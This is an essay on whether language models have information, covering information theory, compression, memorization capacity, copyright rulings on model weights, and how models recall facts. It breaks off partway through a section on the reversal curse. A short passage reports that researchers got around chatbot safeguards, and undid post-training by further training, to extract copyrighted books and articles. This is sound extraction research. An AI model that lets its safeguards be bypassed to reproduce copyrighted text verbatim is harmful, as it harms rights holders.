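# Whether generating information differs from possessing it: representation and meaning in language models

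## What it could mean for a text generator to have information

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and the best-known ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the text they produce is true. Since large models became widely known around 2020, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued over whether these programs have the information in that text and whether they grasp what it is about. The debate draws on older work, including the mathematics of communication from the 1940s and philosophers' theories of knowledge and meaning from the decades that followed. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about the word "have", since a tree trunk, an encyclopedia and a geographer can all have information about something, but hardly in the same sense.

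### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It is a neural network, meaning layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

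After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability, "Sydney" a lower one and "green" almost none. A simple procedure then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random so that likelier tokens come up more often. The procedure adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A model writes a whole essay by repeating these steps.

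Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training that produces the weights into two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm processes text and code, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to make the model's answers more helpful and honest. The finished model is a very large set of numbers and contains no stored sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

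In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only computes likely continuations, from the chatbot built around it. The chatbot also includes software that manages turns in a conversation and hidden opening text that makes a dialogue the likely continuation. Some claims that make no sense about the bare model may make sense about the chatbot.

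### Information as improbability, information as content

Engineers measure information with a theory that the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) developed for telegraphs and telephones in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The theory treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. Selecting one of n equally likely messages yields log₂ n bits. More generally, a message with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits, so improbable messages have more. This quantity also determines how short a code for the text can be. Shannon explicitly set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, his collaborator Weaver gave the extreme case of a sender who can transmit only the King James Bible or the word "Yes". The choice between them amounts to one bit.

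Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. Then "Canberra" has about 0.15 bits of information in Shannon's sense, and "Sydney" has about 4.3. The wrong answer has more information because it is less probable.

Shannon generated text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English. One of his samples contains the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". A language model also repeatedly chooses what comes next based on the preceding text, but it uses a neural network instead of word-pair statistics. It is hard to name any information about English writers that Shannon's statistics contained. It is harder to decide whether a network that can answer questions about English writers has information about them.

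Semantic information is the content of a message. The first detailed theory of it, by the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap in 1952, measured a sentence's content by the possibilities it rules out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, a contradiction then has the most content, because it rules out everything. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, since they did not require information to be true. *From Data to Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2003) does require truth, defining semantic information as data that is well-formed, meaningful and true. This requirement also creates a difficulty. Suppose a caterer will have exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, yet the false sentence is more useful to the caterer. A defender of the truth requirement therefore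 has to treat being informative as separate from being information.

The stricter usage suits language models better, because a model generates true and false sentences by the same process. If every fluent sentence counted as information, a model that named Sydney as Australia's capital would have information about that capital.

### Carrying information

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the stricter usage its best-known definition. Twenty rings in a stump carry the information that the tree is twenty years old, whether or not anyone counts them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, puts it in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

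P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there must be some. The link has to hold by some regularity. If two telephones always happen to ring together by pure coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other call.

A correct sentence can fail to carry the information it states, as an office example in Dretske's later essay *Epistemology and Information* shows. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, Herman loses, and a messenger takes the boss a memo with Herman's name on it. Picking one of eight equally likely people generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The boss receives that amount minus the "equivocation", a measure of how far the memo leaves the outcome open. If the staff are honest and the messenger is careful, the equivocation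 is zero and all 3 bits arrive. But suppose the messenger loses the memo, writes down one of the eight names at random, and happens to write "Herman". The boss reads the same true sentence, but the memo carries no information about who lost, because it leaves each of the eight employees as likely to have lost as before.

Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 mainly because he thinks information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. If the threshold were 0.9, two links at 0.91 each could form a chain that falls below it. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, considered the requirement a mistake but didn't think it undermined the theory. One objection is that nothing in the world is that certain. Dretske replies that any measurement takes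 some background conditions as fixed; nobody, for example, counts the bare possibility of a broken spring as noise in a working voltmeter. From here on, "carrying information" means reliable correlation, which conveys the idea well enough for most purposes.

When applying the definition to a language model, it is easy to confuse two probabilities. The model may assign 0.9 to "Canberra" as the next word, but Dretske's definition uses the probability that Canberra is the capital, given that the model produced "Canberra". A badly trained model could give "Sydney" a probability of nearly 1 and carry no information about the capital. Whether the output carries that information depends on the chain that runs from the Australian government through the people who wrote about it, their texts and the model's weights to the output, and on whether a different capital would have led to a different word.

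Dretske deliberately leaves open whether people can gain knowledge from an instrument that is reliable over only part of its range when they trust all its readings. A meter might be accurate below 100 and erratic above it, while its users, unaware of this, trust every reading. If it correctly shows 84, some philosophers hold that the users know the value, because that reading could not have been wrong. Others say they do not know it, because they would have trusted a reading of 104 just as readily. Users of a language model are in the same position if it is reliable on capitals, unreliable on populations, and equally fluent on both. Whether its answer "Canberra" carries information to them depends on which of its other answers one counts as part of the same channel.

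### From carrying to understanding

Carrying information is the weakest sense of having it. Each row below adds a requirement to the row above, at least on a first reading.

| Sense | What it takes | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying | A reliable correlation with the fact | |
| Storing | A lasting record from which someone or something can recover the fact | Retrieval |
| Representing | An internal state that carries information about the fact, that the system uses for that, and that can be wrong | Use, and the possibility of error |
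| Believing, knowing | Taking the fact to be so, in a way that guides what one does; for knowledge the belief must also be true and properly connected to the fact | Commitment |
| Understanding | A grasp of what the words are about and of how the fact bears on others | Connection to the rest of what one has |

The order has several exceptions. In Dretske's own example, a database can store "Paris is the capital of Italy" exactly as it stores the truth about France, so a record can exist without information. Representations can also be wrong. A child who has learned to recognise birds sees an aeroplane and calls it a bird. An internal state whose function is to carry information about birds has occurred without a bird, which is what Dretske means by a false belief.

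A belief can also be knowledge without carrying information. Dretske defines knowledge, at least of the perceptual kind, as belief caused by information. Suppose a gullible man would believe anyone who told him there were elephants in the garden. His believing it is no sign of elephants. But if he looks out and sees them, he knows they are there because the information in what he saw caused his belief, even though the belief by itself still doesn't carry that information.

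Philosophers disagree most about how belief relates to representation. Dretske treats beliefs as a kind of representation, so his account starts with representation. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose position Millière and Buckner survey, start with belief instead. They argue that people reliably recognise when a model has answered a question, and that answering presupposes beliefs, so we can attribute beliefs to the model without first looking inside the network. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein find good evidence that models have representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's output can change with the wording of a prompt.

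Shanahan's standard for belief is so demanding that it includes much of what the table lists under understanding. He says a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood, and to use the words "true" and "false" as people who share a world use them. Dretske, by contrast, wanted an account on which a frog or a dog could know something without being able to give reasons. So a model might fail Shanahan's test for belief for reasons that would also rule out the dog.

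### One fact in four places

An atlas, a lookup table, a language model and a person can each hold the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

An atlas contains a printed sentence naming a capital city. The sentence carries information if the publisher checked it and would have printed another name had the capital been elsewhere. The atlas then stores that information for as long as the paper lasts, though it does nothing with the sentence. Shanahan accepts that an encyclopedia contains knowledge, but treats "Wikipedia knew that" as a figure of speech.

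A lookup table can pair "Australia" with "Canberra", so that a program returns "Canberra" when someone enters "Australia". Arguably, the entry represents Australia's capital in a thin sense, because its designers gave it a function and it can be wrong, just as a blue patch on a map can wrongly show a lake. But the program can't answer whether the capital is on the coast unless someone has entered that too.

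The language model has no such entry, and its output can continue well beyond the fact. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) shows how two versions of a very small model, with about half a billion weights, answered when asked for Australia's capital. One version gave the correct sentence and stopped. The other gave the same sentence, then added, falsely, that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over three million people. An older and larger model, Llama 2, did better in a sample in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), placing the city inland, in the Australian Capital Territory, and dating its selection as capital to 1908.

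A test that scored only the name of the capital would give all three outputs full marks. The errors in the second output are evidence that the model lacks understanding, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't store the name, since many people can name a capital but are wrong about where it is. These are single samples from small or old models, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

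Sometimes the text does not settle which fact it expresses. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning a mid-sized model wrote before answering where the Sydney Opera House is. The model calls Sydney "the capital", then places the building in Petersham, a suburb. Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so the phrase could be a mistake about the country or a correct statement about the state. Asking the model to clarify would only produce more text of the same kind.

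The person believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and, if the belief was formed in the right way, knows it. They can book a flight based on it, and check it if someone objects. When a friend asks, they answer because they want the friend to know, which philosophers of language call communicative intent. However, their contact with the city may be no better than the model's, since most people outside Australia learned the fact from a teacher or a book.

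Shanahan argues that the difference between person and model is one of kind. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowledge of some fact about twinkling, and there is no such fact. These examples show that knowing which words are likely to come next is distinct from knowing facts about the world, but not that a network with the first kind of knowledge must lack the second, because a good way to predict sentences about geography might be to keep track of geography. Shanahan considers this possibility and rejects it for the bare model because nothing inside it can check its words against the world. Millière and Buckner think that arguments from the training task tend to go wrong here by committing what they call the "redescription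 fallacy", which is to infer that a system only predicts tokens from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting them.

Since the argument from the training task is in dispute, we need a question that evidence can help answer. When a model produces a true sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", in which of the table's senses does this show that the model has the information? Psychologists have long distinguished performance, what a subject does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is meant to reveal. A model can answer correctly by using a shallow pattern in the training text, and it can also have the ability but answer wrongly because of some incidental demand of the task.

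## Compression: how much of its training text a model holds

Storing is the easiest of the senses in the table to measure. A model's weights take up a definite number of bits. Its training text also has a size in bits, but that size depends on how well one can predict the text. Measuring how much of the text the weights hold therefore starts from Shannon's theory, which implies that predicting a text and compressing it are the same task.

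### Why prediction is compression

Shannon's log₂(1/p) can also be written −log₂ p, and the cost of a text is the sum over its tokens:

bits = −log₂ P(token₁) − log₂ P(token₂ | token₁) − log₂ P(token₃ | token₁, token₂) − …

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total. A model with no information about what comes next would give each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary a probability of 1/50,000. Encoding each token would then take about 15.6 bits, and the whole text about 47.

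Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns such predictions into a file of almost exactly that length. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible token, each as wide as the token's probability, and keeps the segment for the text's first token. The sender then divides that segment according to the model's predictions for the second token, and so on. With the probabilities above, the segment narrows to 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. The file is a binary fraction inside the last segment, and a segment that narrow takes about six binary digits to identify. The receiver needs an identical copy of the model to draw the same segments, and recovers the text exactly by checking at each step which segment the fraction falls in.

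Pretraining raises the probability of the actual next token, which lowers this same sum. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that standard training already optimizes for maximum compression. Conversely, a compressor can be used to generate text. If adding a word to a text makes the output of gzip, an ordinary file compressor, n bits longer, one can assign the word a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and generate text by sampling from such probabilities. Hardly anyone would say that gzip has knowledge, so generating text is by itself weak evidence that a program has any.

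Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, had trained mainly on text, but it reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Chinchilla had probably not stored those images. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, and it picked up the regularities in each 2,048-byte chunk while processing it. So a model can compress a file well without holding any of it.

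These percentages leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs as well. Counting it changes the result for the Wikipedia text completely:

| Compressor | Compressed size, model not counted | Compressed size, model counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |

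Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than the single gigabyte being compressed. Counting the weights, a model that size saves space only when it compresses much more text. The small network had trained on the first tenth of this same Wikipedia file, and when Delétang and colleagues gave it images, it more than doubled their size.

Llama 2's compression rate of 8.9% comes to about 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 3 bits for a four-character token. This is a useful estimate of how much information must still be stored to reproduce ordinary prose when a model's predictions are available.

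### The blurry JPEG

In 2013 a German construction company noticed that its Xerox photocopier was changing floor plans. Three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The machine used lossy compression, which permanently discards part of the original. It had stored one image for the three similar-looking labels and printed it three times. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the copier to explain language models in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023).

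Chiang imagines someone who is about to lose the internet and wants to keep all its text on a server with one per cent of the space it needs. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that much, so this person writes an algorithm that stores statistical regularities instead of words. Chiang infers that they can never recover an exact quotation, because the words are gone. The program has to estimate missing text from what lies on either side, as image software fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. The estimates are fluent prose, so a wrong one is as hard to spot as the copier's wrong but clearly printed numbers. Chiang thinks the false statements that people call hallucinations are compression artifacts of this sort.

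He also explains that such a program seems to understand because it paraphrases, which teachers take as a sign that a student has learned. A program that answered every question with a verbatim quotation would preserve more of the original text but impress people less.

Chiang himself sets out the best-known reply. The shortest version of a file containing a million sums would probably include a program for doing arithmetic, since a calculator can regenerate all the answers. If each line adds two five-digit numbers, the question takes about 33 bits. The answer takes about 17 more for someone who can't add and has to guess among the possible totals, but someone who can add needs no extra bits. Including the rule for addition therefore saves around 17 million bits, a third of the file, and the rule itself takes up very little space. In general, the best compression of data that follow a rule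 includes the rule. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher and one of Delétang's co-authors, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss, because he believes that doing it very well requires understanding the text.

Chiang accepted the logic but denied that language models had reached that point. GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first ChatGPT, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 10% of five-digit problems right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Hardly any web page contains "245 + 821", so it wasn't simply reciting answers, and what it had learned was something between a list of answers and the rule for addition. This evidence is now out of date, because later models add five-digit numbers reliably.

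The reply also has limits. Training only approaches the best compression, and a rule saves space only if it covers enough cases. Rules also don't help with arbitrary information. Knowing how to add doesn't reduce the space needed for the questions in the file of sums, and no rule gives the name of Australia's capital. A model has to store such things or guess them, and Chiang's account of hallucination fits the guesses well. He wrote that he would drop the analogy once models produced text good enough to train new models, which depends on whether a generator can add information.

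### How many bits fit in a weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much arbitrary material a model can store. They begin by objecting to the usual test, which counts a text as memorized if someone can get the model to output it. A model that correctly writes out the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen them in training or calculated them.

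Their own definition uses compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that having the model shortens the shortest possible description of the text. No one can compute the shortest possible description in general, so they use the length of the arithmetic code instead. Part of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language, which they call generalization. To remove it, they compare the model with a reference model, which for ordinary text is usually a larger one trained on much more data:

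memorized bits = log₂ [P_model(text) / P_reference(text)],

or zero if the reference model gives the text the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the model under test gives it 2⁻¹⁰. The model then holds 30 bits about that particular sentence. If both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, both give the right digits a high probability and the score is close to zero.

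To measure a model's capacity, the researchers used training data with no patterns to generalize from. They made sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token held exactly 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on increasingly large sets of these sequences. Models with enough capacity memorized the small sets completely. On larger sets, they reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 6.9 million weights, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Giving each weight 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

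The models behaved differently on ordinary text, which has patterns as well as arbitrary details. When the training set fitted within their capacity, they memorized it and predicted new text badly, and they did worst when the set was almost as large as their capacity. Once the set exceeded capacity, they memorized less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and texts have general patterns in common. If so, forgetting particulars is part of how a model learns the language, which is a more favourable view of lossy compression than Chiang's.

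The same experiments show that a model's weights can carry information about which texts it was trained on even when the texts can't be recovered. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the models could complete them. Models trained on very small sets always could. With large sets, the success rate fell to the rate for sequences the models had never seen, so even the successes were ordinary prediction. A weaker test is to determine only whether a given sequence was in the training set, using the higher probability that models give to text they were trained on. In some cases this test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, although the researchers could extract none of the sequences.

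Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits,

or about 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 15 × 10¹² tokens, this comes to about 0.002 bits per token. If a token of ordinary prose still costs about 3 bits after good prediction, the model could hold less than a thousandth of its training text word for word, even if it used its whole capacity for that. The calculation applies a figure from models with at most 20 million weights to one 400 times larger, so it gives an order of magnitude and no more.

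A model with an average this low can still hold whole books. A novel of 80,000 words has about 108,000 tokens. At 3 bits each, they take up about 40 kilobytes, or about one part in 90,000 of that model's capacity. Morris and colleagues had also carefully removed duplicates from their text, whereas a famous novel is copied and quoted many times on the web, and each repetition is another chance for its wording to be stored in the weights during training.

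### Passages that come out whole

A. Feder Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, a fact about the weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the memorized text. Extraction is the usual evidence of memorization, but only if the match is long and the prompt didn't supply it. If a prompt quotes the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot can just copy the prompt. Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. At 3 bits per token, a model that wasn't trained on a passage would have about one chance in 2¹⁵⁰ of producing 50 tokens of it in a row. Stock phrases and legal boilerplate are easier to predict, but the 50-token requirement leaves a very large margin for that.

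*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), also led by Cooper, tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books. By the study's method, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced all 300-odd pages of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word.

Commercial chatbots seldom recite like this, because post-training steers them away from continuing a text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers four commercial models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued passages from books when asked, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. They then extracted four entire books from Claude nearly verbatim, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Chiang's claim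 that one can never get an exact match is therefore false for some texts, although it probably holds for most of the web.

A model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the text is absent from its weights. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public interface to undo part of its post-training. It then produced passages from *New York Times* articles in its earlier training data, which means the passages were already in the weights before the further training.

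A test can also easily overstate how much of a text a model holds. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training on other books. The researchers divided each book into excerpts, had a model summarise each one, and asked the tested model to write a passage from each summary 100 times. A book with 300 excerpts therefore yields 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. If a run of five words from the book appeared in any output, the researchers counted it as reproduced everywhere it occurred in the book.

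Cooper considers this measurement invalid, and rough numbers support the objection. Five words are about seven tokens, so at 3 bits each a given five-word run has a probability of about one in two million. But 30,000 outputs of 400 words contain about 12 million places where a run could begin, and common phrases are far more probable than average. The summaries may also have given away some of the wording. The researchers removed exact overlaps of five words or more between prompt and output, but this would miss shorter or slightly rephrased overlaps. They also ran no control to show how much coverage to expect from chance and leakage, such as the same procedure on a book too recent for the model to have seen. Cooper does accept the paper's unbroken matches of hundreds of words as genuine extraction, and finds it very plausible that further training could expose large amounts of memorized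 text.

### Two courts on the word "contain"

Copyright law restricts copying, so a judge may have to decide whether a set of weights contains a copy of a work. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's description. The photo agency Getty Images sued its developer, Stability AI. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training, but its witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the training had run on servers outside the UK, and Getty dropped its claim about the training. Getty also dropped a claim about the program's output images after Stability blocked the prompts used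 to generate them. Its remaining argument was that the weights themselves were an "infringing copy" that people brought into the country by downloading them.

In the High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs. It did not claim that the weights stored the photographs, and argued that they didn't need to. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an infringing copy can be intangible, like a downloaded file, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held one. She found that the weights had never held a copy and were purely the product of patterns learned in training.

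She relied partly on a comparison of sizes. One training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1, so the weights can't hold all the images. But like the figure of 0.002 bits per token, this ratio doesn't rule out storing some of the training data. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of training images, and that duplicates in the training data were presumably the main cause. However, the court had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's images.

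On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were copies in the weights. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT was producing lyrics in full or nearly so. On 31 July 2026, the same chamber reached the same conclusion about music in GEMA's case against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. According to the dpa-AFX news report *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*, the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, reasoned that songs can't go into the training and come out recognisable while the copyright disappears in between.

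Suno objected that its weights contained only learned patterns and that GEMA's prompts had forced the resemblance. According to an account of the ruling published by the German software company DATEV, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Lyrics partly constrain a song's rhythm, but they don't determine its tune. The case was about the music, not the words, so the prompts had not supplied most of what GEMA was trying to extract.

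Schwager's remark is about rights, but a parallel argument applies to information. Everything in an output must come from the prompt, the weights or chance. If the prompt and chance can't fully explain a long match with a particular song, the rest must have come from the weights. Extraction researchers rely on the same inference.

Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA showed particular works coming out of the models, while Getty conceded the point about storage. Smith's test might even have favoured Getty if Getty had recovered its own photographs from the weights and she had accepted that recovering a picture shows that the weights contain it. The London experts agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a JPEG file stores only numbers from which a program calculates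 the pixel values, and it is still a copy of the photograph. The difference is that any image viewer recovers the picture from a JPEG every time, whereas getting a text out of a model takes a suitable prompt and sometimes many attempts.

If storing content means keeping a lasting record from which someone can recover it, the Munich court was right about the lyrics. The London court's finding about Getty's photographs is sound on the evidence the court had, but it doesn't show that image models in general store no pictures.

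Both rulings went to appeal. OpenAI challenged the first Munich decision, and the case was still not final at the time of the Suno ruling, according to cash.ch's *Deutsches Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. Suno was considering its own appeal. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means. Getty was about to argue its case before the Court of Appeal when the law firm Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* in 2026. Getty still argues that a model can be an infringing copy without ever having contained one, so it could win without proof that the weights store any photographs.

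## Having a fact and producing it when asked

A model that recites a whole chapter must have the chapter in its weights, since it could not produce one by luck. A one-word answer is much weaker evidence that the model already had the fact, and the same is true of people. Most people have never considered whether wild zebras wear overcoats, but they will say no at once if asked. It is unclear whether they already believed this or formed the belief when they heard the question.

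### Beliefs one has and beliefs one would form

The philosopher Robert Audi argued in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that having a belief differs from being disposed to form one. Someone with a dispositional belief already has its content in memory and only needs to retrieve it. Someone with only a disposition to believe has no such record and would form the belief on considering the question, but may give the same answer just as fast.

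Dispositional beliefs also contrast with occurrent ones, which a person is currently thinking about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently when the thought comes to him and dispositionally the rest of the time. The same entry raises a problem about storage. Anyone who believes there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but no mind stores all of that. A common solution is that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from what they have stored. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "tacit belief" in much the same way, with the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. But swiftness is a matter of degree, so this solution draws no clear boundary between what people believe and what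 they could work out.

Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, rejects the solution because being disposed to believe something doesn't amount to believing it, just as being disposed to break doesn't make a glass broken. Byrne also points out that when someone first mentions that a stopped clock is right twice a day, we naturally say we didn't believe it before.

A model could have stored its answer or derived it when asked, the two cases Audi distinguishes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest that a model's dispositional representations would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary activity as it processes a prompt. This is a sensible first division, but the weights also contain whatever procedures the model uses to derive new answers from old ones. Finding out whether a particular answer was stored or derived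 therefore requires examining how the model produced it.

### How a model recalls a fact

Inside a model, every token of the prompt has its own long list of numbers, which each layer revises using attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' lists into later tokens' lists, and feed-forward blocks transform each list separately.

Mor Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They cut attention connections between chosen tokens at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found three steps:

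1. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward blocks enrich the list at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music". They add many attributes of the company, most of them irrelevant to the question.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here ownership, to the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token extract the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched list. The model then gives "Apple" a high probability.

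The word "Apple" was nowhere in the prompt, so the connection between the two companies came from the weights.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had already tried to find where such connections are. They added noise to the subject's name so that GPT-2 XL no longer completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Then they restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring it in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought back the right answer. They also changed the weights of a single feed-forward block so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it also did so when the prompts were worded differently.

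This made it seem that each fact was stored at one place in the network and could be overwritten there. Later results weakened that view. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the noise-and-restore test was almost no guide to which layer to edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if Johnny Depp has a new son called Jack, then Lily-Rose Depp has a new brother. Edited models often missed such consequences, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that earlier tests had fed the model the correct preceding tokens as it generated each answer. Without that help, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared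 with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The weights do cause the answers, but a fact in them is less like an entry in a table than the first editing results suggested.

Some answers need two facts. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). To trace the steps, they built a substitute for parts of the network from components called features, which have a recognisable meaning more often than the parts they replace, and recorded which features affected which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the words "capital" and "state" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital features raised the probability of "Austin".

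The researchers tested this by changing the model's internal activity to see whether its output changed as predicted. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with the Byzantine Empire, "Constantinople". Those answers would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas and Austin. But there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model had apparently memorized some of that association too. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

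In Audi's terms, the model seems to have stored the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it largely forms the combined answer when asked. The network computes something in either case, so the distinction depends on whether the weights contain a lasting record of the fact itself or only of the premises. This is hard to guess from outside, and a model may have stored a fact that a person would derive. For example, a large model may well have stored the fact that zebras don't wear overcoats, because philosophers have been writing about that example for decades.

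### Facts that come out in one direction only

Someone who has learned that A is B can normally name B when asked about A, and A when asked about B. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When questions followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 answered up to 96.7% of them correctly. When the order was reversed, it got almost none right and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

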